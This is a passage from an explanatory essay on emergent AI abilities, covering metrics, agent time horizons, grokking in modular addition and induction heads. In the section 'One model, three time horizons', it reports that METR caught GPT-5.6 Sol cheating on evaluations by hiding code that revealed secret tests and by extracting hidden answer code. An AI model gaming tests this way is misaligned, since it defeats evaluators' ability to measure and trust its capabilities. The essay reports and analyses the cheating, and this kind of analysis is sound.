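Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This seems right for the arithmetic tasks, although the probability of a fully correct answer is a product of the probabilities for each step rather than a sum. The image experiments show that a choice of metric *can* produce a jump, but not how many of the published jumps arose that way. The paper explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and it allows that some may appear abruptly because the scaling law itself has a break.

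### What better metrics leave unexplained

One reply is that people often care about exact success. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a payment with one wrong digit may go to a stranger. If a model goes from getting 1% of payments right to getting 80% right, it has become useful over that range, however smoothly its accuracy on each digit improved. Havlík makes the related point that the dispute is also about what a metric indicates about mastery of the task, not only about its mathematical form. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences.

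This reply shows that the jump in usefulness is real, and it is compatible with the stepwise explanation. Anyone who wants to know whether a model can do a dangerous task needs the exact score, but partial credit may give an earlier warning that the ability is developing.

The more serious objection is that some jumps remain under continuous metrics. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled emergence, and several papers have since looked for cases that remain after rescoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance during training on two broad multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain value. This is evidence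 of a bend in the curve rather than a jump, but multiple-choice grading can't have caused it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also reports breaks in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), disputes the claim that jumps disappear. It lists modular arithmetic, translation from French to English and questions about the periodic table among the tasks where discontinuities remain. It also criticises the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench. That score divides the range of the results by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared change). If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 and the typical change is 10, so the score is 8.5. This is below the threshold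 for emergence, even though the last model is far better than the third. If the models scored 18%, 19%, 20% and 90%, the same final jump would give a score of 72. The search could therefore easily have missed some jumps, especially in families with only a few models.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares addition models trained with different seeds. When the models were tested on longer sums, their results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. To rule out an effect of exact-match scoring, the paper replaced it with the largest loss on any single token of the answer. The two clusters remained, and this metric can't create a gap by itself, because the largest loss changes smoothly if the loss on every token does.

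The formula p^L explains little about these models. Two training runs with different seeds can end up in different clusters, and saying that one has a higher p than the other only restates the difference we wanted to explain. In some other cases, researchers have found a better explanation, a mechanism inside the network that forms during the jump.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

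*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, found that smooth metrics often fail to make abilities predictable on multiple-choice questions, though they were also expected to do this. It used five model families and twelve benchmarks, and measured how closely the models' scores on each question tracked their training compute.

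To score a multiple-choice question, a tester takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, converts it to a probability, divides by the total probability of all the listed options, and checks whether the correct option has the highest probability. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the original logarithm had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. After the division, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The final check weakened the correlation further.

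Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score, we would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale. The Brier score doesn't help much, because it also depends on the wrong options.

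A curve can therefore be smooth and still turn in a way that nobody predicted. An explanation of how a model came to favour the correct answer must also account for the incorrect answers competing with it.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The formula also applies, with some caution, to an agent that has to take many actions in a row. If each action succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the episode, the agent will finish half of all tasks that have n actions, where pⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives

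n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

For p = 0.99, n is about 69 actions; for p = 0.995 it is 138, and for p = 0.999 it is 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can manage. On a task of 500 actions, an agent with p = 0.99 succeeds less than 1% of the time and one with p = 0.999 succeeds 61% of the time, although their success rates on single actions differ by less than one percentage point.

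METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures something similar. Its best-known statistic is the 50% time horizon, which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains is how long a human would need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. It is not how long the agent can run. METR has people and models attempt the same software tasks, fits a logistic curve to a model's success rates against the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

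The philosopher Toby Ord connected these horizons to the formula in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that a very simple model fitted METR's data well. On this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, so its success rate halves at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of a sample. If T is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task that takes a human time t is

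S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

The horizon for 80% success is therefore about a third of T, and the horizon for 99% success is about a seventieth of T. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

Ord thought the fit suggested that agents fail longer tasks more often because those tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one subtask means failing the task. He left open whether the pattern holds for other collections of tasks. There is some reason to doubt this explanation even for METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that very few of them punish mistakes. If an agent can notice and repair an error, its chance of success doesn't follow p^L.

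The same curve could also arise without any chain of steps. Suppose an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, and more of the longer tasks are too hard for it, as a share of tasks of that length. Its average success rate would then fall with length, possibly along the same curve. We can't tell from success rates alone which of these is happening within an episode.

### When one mistake leads to another

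Independence can also fail in the other direction. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this by giving language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the prompt listed some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task repeats the same simple operation and needs no planning or outside knowledge.

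Larger models kept going correctly for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect at the start. But accuracy per step fell as the turns went on. This could have been because the conversation got longer, or because a wrong total makes every later total wrong. Sinha and colleagues controlled for the second by counting a step as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, whether or not that total was right. To test the first, they varied the number of wrong answers in the conversation history and compared accuracy at the same late turn. The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Making the models bigger didn't remove it, but letting them reason before answering reduced it.

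Suppose, for example, that an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step until its first mistake, and a 10% chance at each step after that. Over 100 steps, it will make about 4.3 mistakes on average, and 37% of its runs will contain none.

Suppose one investigator tests each step separately, with no earlier mistakes in the record. She finds an error rate of 1% at every step and expects one mistake per run, which is less than a quarter of the true number. A second investigator looks at complete runs and finds an average error rate of 4.3% over all the steps. If he puts this into the formula, he gets 0.957¹⁰⁰, or about 1%, as the share of runs without mistakes. The true share is about thirty times higher, because mistakes cluster in runs that have already gone wrong.

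Both investigators have accurate information about the steps, but they leave out how one step affects the next. Once we add that the first mistake raises the error rate from 1% to 10%, we can derive both the average number of mistakes and the share of perfect runs from the steps. But we can no longer explain each step separately and then combine the results.

An all-or-nothing score would not detect self-conditioning. If each step is 99% accurate when no errors precede it, the chance of completing 100 steps perfectly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, with or without self-conditioning, because every step in a perfect run follows only correct steps. Self-conditioning matters when a run can still succeed after a few mistakes, because an agent that could have recovered from one error may not recover from the several that follow it.

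### One model, three time horizons

The measured steepness of METR's trend depends on the choice of tasks. When METR updated its task pool in January 2026, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). The models had not changed, but the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

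The estimates for the best models are also very imprecise. Lee notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy". Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its abilities. Its estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, but Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

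GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, raised a different problem in June 2026. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

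| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

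Under the first rule, there is no jump. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. Under the last rule, Sol's horizon is more than twenty times that of Opus 4.6. To choose between these results, METR looked at Sol's performance on other benchmarks and at the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

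This is a harder problem than the one with GPT-3's arithmetic, where everyone agreed on the correct sum and giving partial credit made the jump disappear. With Sol, it is unclear what should count as doing the task. We can't resolve this with a smoother metric or a fuller record of the agent's actions, because someone who knew exactly how Sol extracted the hidden source code would still have to decide whether to call that run a success.

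METR has since moved towards tasks for which success is harder to define. Its latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. When models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

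Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is large and growing. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the horizon for 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. His evidence counts more against those extrapolations than against METR's measurements, which covered a particular set of automatically scored tasks.

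The formula is also harder to apply to the new tasks. Designing a good evaluation doesn't break down into steps that we can count and check like the digits in a sum, and a design can be useless even if nobody can identify the step that went wrong.

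## Modular addition: a network that memorises first and generalises later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. Their most dramatic example is division modulo 97, in which the numbers start again at 0 after 96. The network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 updates. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance for about 100,000 updates, then rose until it was nearly perfect by about the millionth. The researchers called this delayed generalisation grokking.

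Each number was a separate symbol with no internal structure, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The network could learn the structure only from the table, much as one solves a sudoku. Generalising took longer with less data. On a table of permutations of five objects, when the training set was about 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

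Grokking is a good test of stepwise explanation because researchers have worked out, almost completely, how some of these networks compute their answers.

### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and was tested on the rest. It soon got every training example right, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 updates. Every update used the whole training set, so a new or unusual example cannot have caused the jump.

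To see how the network adds, imagine a circle with 113 equally spaced positions. For a chosen frequency k, put the number n at position k × n, going round as often as necessary. Its coordinates on the circle are cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113, and as n increases they rise and fall like waves. The network then does the following:

1. It represents the inputs a and b by their sines and cosines at a few frequencies.
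2. Its attention heads and neurons multiply these together, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, its output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 if c is correct.
4. It adds up these cosines over all the frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total score.

For example, 100 + 20 is 120, or 7 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 is 140° round the circle and 20 is 172° round. The cosines of these angles are −0.768 and −0.990, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.139. The first identity gives 0.768 × 0.990 − 0.640 × 0.139, or about 0.67. This is also the cosine for the number 7, which is at 312°, the sum of the two angles.

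The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are the scores for the correct answer and three wrong ones, if every frequency counts equally (in the real network the weights differ somewhat):

| Frequency | 7 (correct) | 8 | 15 | 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
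| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total (before rounding) | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The waves all peak together only at 7, the right answer. At frequency 14 alone, 15 scores 0.998 and is hard to distinguish from 7, but adding frequency 35 sharply lowers its score. With only frequencies 14 and 35, 104 still scores almost as high as 7, and adding frequency 52 lowers its score.

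There is strong evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, but removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3%.

### Gradual progress before the jump

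Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to examine earlier stages of training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track the growth of the mechanism and change more smoothly than the test results.

Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the scores except the waves at the key frequencies. It is low if the wave mechanism can do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can answer those examples from memory, without the mechanism. The two measures divide the run into three phases:

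| Phase | Updates | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training and test curves are flat for 8,000 updates. But the rising excluded loss shows that the network gradually relies less on memory for the training examples and more on the waves. The mechanism is in place well before the test results improve.

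Test accuracy lags because the memorised part of the network also affects its answers to unseen pairs, where it doesn't help. Suppose that, for one such pair, the wave mechanism adds g points to the correct answer and the memorised part adds m points to a wrong one. The network is right only if g is larger than m. If g rises steadily from 0 to 10 while m falls steadily from 10 to 0, the answer changes from wrong to right when both pass 5. If most pairs reach this point at about the same time, test accuracy jumps.

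This resembles the effect of all-or-nothing scoring on arithmetic tests, but scoring can't fully explain it, because the test loss has no pass threshold and also drops suddenly. The sum of the squared weights also falls faster during cleanup, and even the restricted loss curve changes slope when grokking begins. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual "rather than being a sudden shift". That is right about how the mechanism forms, but the cleanup is fairly abrupt.

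### Why the network switches

Most of these networks train with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each update. It is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) · (sum of squared weights),

where λ sets the strength of the pull. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this penalty causes the switch. They call an internal mechanism that produces answers a circuit. A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can both get every training example right, but the generalising one is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally high scores with smaller weights. So even after the network fits its training examples, training can still reduce the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

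This explains a delay only if the generalising circuit is also slower to learn. The researchers tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on the test questions and one confidently wrong. Each table's strength was the product of two adjustable numbers, as in the two-weight network described earlier, so a table gained strength slowly if one of its numbers started near zero. When the correct table was slower but more efficient, the test loss fell after a delay. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast, there was no delay.

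A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, whereas a generalising circuit does not. The theory therefore also predicts a critical training-set size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network which had already grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on a set well below this size. They observed this effect, which they called ungrokking. Although the smaller set contained only examples it had already seen and answered correctly, the network's accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero. As predicted, accuracy fell at about the same training-set size whatever the strength of the weight decay.

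They also looked for semi-grokking, in which the two circuits are so evenly matched that the network generalises late and only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed it, including one that reached 83% test accuracy. The theory allowed semi-grokking but didn't require it, so ungrokking is much stronger evidence for the theory, which predicted it when, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported it before.

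The main difficulty is that Power and colleagues' most dramatic run used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent has other effects that favour efficient circuits. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting). Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, worked at some settings, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

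The delay also depends on the data and the starting weights. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised immediately when trained on at least 60% of the pairs, but had not generalised after 40,000 updates when trained on 10% or 20%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also reports that larger training sets remove the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic.

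### The clock and the pizza

A network that has learned to add may have learned a different method from the one described above. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One was standard and used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other had constant attention, so it couldn't use attention to multiply its inputs. It also placed the numbers on circles, but then combined them by a different method, which they call the Pizza.

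The Pizza method can be illustrated on a 12-hour clock face. It uses the point halfway between the marks for the two numbers being added. For 1 and 3, this point lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. For 12 and 4, it lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and for 6 and 10 it lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. All these pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line nearest to the midpoint.

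This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although their sums are different. Zhong and colleagues found the corresponding weakness in the second network, whose scores for correct answers depended on how far apart the two inputs were. The Pizza formula predicts this dependence, but the Clock formula doesn't. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network compensates by using several circles, since one circle got only 33% of the sums right but three got 91%.

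Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two methods as they varied the width of the network and the strength of its attention. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others learned methods without circles. So efficiency may explain why a network stops memorising, but we can't tell from its accuracy why it adds in one way rather than another. To explain that, we need to know more about its architecture and starting weights.

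### Predicting when generalisation appears

Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would grok. Their progress measures depend on knowing the finished mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, observes that researchers typically use progress measures this way, analysing the network at the end of training and then going back to the earlier checkpoints. In more recent theoretical work, researchers try to derive the mechanism, or its timing, beforehand.

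Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, starts from the update rule for a network with one hidden layer, and divides training into three stages. At first, the output weights fit the training examples using the random responses of the hidden neurons, which amounts to memorising. Weight decay keeps this fit slightly imperfect, and the remaining error gives the hidden neurons a useful gradient. In the second stage, each hidden neuron learns on its own. Its weights w change so as to increase

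E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²,

where X contains the inputs, Y the correct answers (adjusted to average zero) and σ is the neuron's nonlinear function. E is large if the neuron's responses vary closely with the correct answers. Tian proves that for addition with an odd modulus, and with σ(x) = x², every local maximum of E is a wave of a single frequency. The theory thus derives the waves that Nanda and colleagues had found by inspecting a trained network.

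In the third stage, the neurons begin to affect what one another learn. Once some have learned certain frequencies, the gradient pushes the rest towards the missing ones. An explanation that treats each neuron separately is therefore a good approximation in the second stage but not in the third.

The scaling law gives the amount of data a network needs to generalise, but doesn't predict the update at which it will do so. Tian proves that if the training pairs are a random sample, the useful maxima very probably survive as long as the number of pairs is at least some constant times M log M, where M is the modulus. There are M² pairs altogether, so the share the network needs shrinks as log M / M. Going from modulus 23 to modulus 127, for example, should reduce it by a factor of about 3.6. Tian's experiments fit this law well, but the key proofs assume squared-error loss, the squared nonlinearity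 and a hidden layer that is wide but not too wide.

Tian also explains how a network could generalise without weight decay. The hidden neurons get a useful gradient early in training as well, before the output weights have fitted the examples. If the learning rate is high enough at that point, they may learn enough for the network to generalise later.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) compares the size of a network's weights after memorising with their size after generalising. It finds that the delay between the two stages grows linearly with the logarithm of this ratio, for both modular addition and multiplication. The logarithm makes sense because weight decay removes a fixed proportion of each weight at every update, so halving large weights takes as long as halving small ones. In sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few of the input bits contain an odd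 number of ones, the generalising solution has larger weights than the memorising one, and networks generalised without a delay, as the theory predicted. But to predict the delay in a new run, one has to estimate weight sizes that the network hasn't reached yet, presumably from earlier runs.

### What the list of updates doesn't tell us

A full account of the updates in Nanda and colleagues' run entails the jump and includes the interactions between the weights, so it passes the first two tests. But we could read through every update without learning why the network generalised after 10,000 updates rather than after 1,400, when it already had the training examples right. The updates around the 10,000th are much like those before them, using the same data and the same rule.

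The network switched from memorising to generalising because a generalising circuit had been growing slowly and could produce the same scores as the memorising circuit with smaller weights. This is still a reductive explanation, since both circuits consist of the network's weights and compete entirely through the training updates. But it groups the weights into circuits, which a list of updates doesn't do. We can also infer from it that the network would have gone on memorising if it had too few examples, and would have generalised without delay if it had many more. As with Putnam's peg, someone who had only the detailed account would have to redo the calculation to find this out.

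Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, think that explanations in terms of circuits are too local. They attribute the change to a spontaneous simplification of the network's whole structure. They are right that the change involves the whole network, but their explanation may be compatible with the competition between circuits, since removing the memorised part during cleanup simplifies the network.

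We have a good explanation of why these networks grok at all, but a much poorer one of why one seed groks before another. All five seeds that Nanda and colleagues tried had finished memorising after about 1,400 updates, but the later phases came at different times. Varma and colleagues say they don't know how the starting weights determine which circuits a network finds, or why generalising circuits develop more slowly.

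### Larger models

Grokking requires training a network repeatedly on a limited set of examples. When Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on five-digit addition with new random examples at every step, training and test loss fell together. The same kind of network grokked when it had only 700 training examples. A large language model that rarely trains on the same text twice has less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later, although its training loss may still fall abruptly.

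The theory of two competing circuits may not carry over to language models either. Varma and colleagues point out that it assumes there are no circuits between the memorising and generalising kinds. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the circuits for these to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning. Many small transitions at different times could easily look like steady improvement. Understanding a single circuit in a one-layer network also took a great deal of manual work, and restricted and excluded loss apply only to networks that do modular addition.

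The warning that flat test results can hide learning does carry over. For 8,000 updates, a tester who looked only at this network's accuracy would have thought it had stopped learning, while the mechanism that would soon solve the task was already forming. The same could happen in a larger model, and we might not notice if we didn't know what mechanism to look for.

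## In-context copying: a skill that needs several attention heads at once

In-context copying is a language model's ability to continue a repeated passage from its earlier occurrence. Researchers know what mechanism to look for behind this skill, which models acquire abruptly and early in training. Unlike grokking, this change is visible in the training loss.

### Two heads in two layers

Suppose a text mentions Mrs Dursley, and the word "Mrs" later comes up again. A model that copies will predict "Dursley". It needs at least two attention heads for this, in different layers:

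1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head passes information from each token to the one after it. The position of "Dursley" now holds a record that "Mrs" came just before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head compares the second "Mrs" with the records at all the earlier positions. It finds a match at "Dursley" and copies that word forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training, so it doesn't rely on a memorised list of common phrases.

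To see what can go wrong, we need a little more detail. A head computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every position. It compares the query at the current position i with the key at each position j up to that point, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

An attention head's output at position i is a weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. The weights aᵢⱼ, called the head's attention pattern, determine where the head takes information from, and the values vⱼ determine what information it takes.

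In the first layer, the key at "Dursley" depends only on "Dursley" and its position, so it can't match "Mrs". The previous-token head adds the information that "Mrs" came before, and the second layer can then compute a key that does match. This is why an ordinary one-layer transformer can't copy this way, and why neither head is much use for copying without the other.

### A bump in the loss curve

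Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The models' in-context learning improved in the same window. The researchers measured this by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. (At 0.4, the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high late in the text as early in it.)

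The ordinary loss curve also had a small bump at this point, the only stretch of training where it became steeper instead of flatter. The bump is remarkable because the curve averages over everything a model is learning, so most individual skills, such as arithmetic, would change it far too little to see.

Copying made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, the models improved at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

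Induction heads and in-context learning might appear at the same time because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the models may have been learning at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with much else. To test this, they changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, which gives an induction head what it needs without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

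The researchers also removed induction heads from small trained models, and those made only of attention layers lost almost all in-context learning. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that this shows only that the trained model needs the heads, not that the skill appeared because they formed. The experiment with the changed architecture is better evidence that it did, though mostly for small models.

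It is less clear how far induction heads explain other kinds of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt, cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), found that models rely on a different set of heads to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

### Patching later attention into an earlier model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked more closely at the moment when a model begins to copy. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has ten runs with different seeds, because *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the original five.

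In the main test, the prompt contains a string of tokens and then the same string again without its last token. A model passes if it gives the missing token the highest probability. For each run that passed at the end of training, the researchers used binary search to find the first checkpoint that passed, which takes at most eight tries for 154 checkpoints. This method assumes that a model doesn't lose the ability to copy the string once it has learned it, which they confirmed. They defined the point of emergence as the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passed and the one before it.

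All models with 160 million or 410 million parameters eventually passed, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned sooner on average, although runs of the same size learned at very different times. In the run plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. This probability is a continuous measure, so a pass mark can't have created the jump. However, most checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, and the change might look gradual with more frequent checkpoints.

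The next experiment used activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run to find out what that value causes. Baherwani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the last checkpoint that failed and the first that passed. In one head of the earlier model, they replaced the attention pattern with the later model's pattern. The earlier model kept its own values v and everything else. They then measured how much the probability of the right token had changed, and repeated this for every head. (They left out heads that had merely shifted attention to the first token, which is a common habit of attention heads and has little to do with the task.)

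No single head accounted for the skill. When the researchers patched the 16 heads with the largest effects together, they recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could then copy the string, which it could not yet do unaided. Patching fewer heads recovered less. Two of the 16, both needed for the task, had changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to the patterns we would expect, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

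The results were similar for three other tasks: finishing a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. In the last task, one head attended mainly to "John" before the jump and to "Mary", the right answer, after it.

So the earlier model could already use the relevant information, but was not attending to it. We shouldn't conclude that it had a general ability to copy, because the later model's attention pattern is specific to the prompt and, for copying, points to the token that is the answer. Patching in that pattern comes close to supplying the answer. The result is good evidence about which part of the mechanism was missing, but weaker evidence about how close the model was to learning that part.

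Baherwani and colleagues found that a model also learns to copy different strings at different times within the same training run. In seven of the largest models, they compared the 16 most important heads for each of two strings. On average, about six heads were important for both strings, where random choice would give one or two. In one of the seven models, only two were. Copying different strings therefore relies on overlapping but not identical groups of heads.

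### Dividing the credit

Joint dependence is easiest to see with two patches and some invented numbers. Suppose the earlier model gives the right token a probability of 0.02. Patching the previous-token head alone raises it to 0.03, and so does patching the induction head alone. Patching both raises it to 0.80. If the separate effects simply added up, the result would be 0.04. The interaction is the part that they leave out:

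0.80 − 0.03 − 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.76

Almost all of the total gain of 0.78 comes from the interaction between the patches. Taking logarithms doesn't separate their contributions, as it would for the steps in the arithmetic tasks, where the chance of a correct answer was a product. Each patch alone multiplies the probability by 1.5, so if their effects simply multiplied, the two together would give a probability of only 0.045.

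How much of the gain is due to each head? There are several ways to answer:

| Rule for dividing the gain | Previous-token head | Induction head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the previous-token head first | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Patch the induction head first | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Average the two orders | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Start with both and undo one | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.54 |

Averaging the orders gives the Shapley value from game theory. Its appeal is that it treats the two heads alike and its shares add up to the real total. But we impose these requirements on a division of credit, and nothing in the network requires us to choose them. All four rows follow from the same four probabilities, so two people who prefer different rows can agree about what the model would do under every combination of patches. They then have no fact left to disagree about, just as there is no fact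 about how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

As in the earlier example of the two weights, the separate effects fail the entailment test unless we add the interaction.

Interactions between heads also make the important ones hard to find. Baherwani and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of patching each one alone, so they could easily have missed a head that helps only in combination with others. Testing every combination of just 16 heads would take 65,536 runs of the model.

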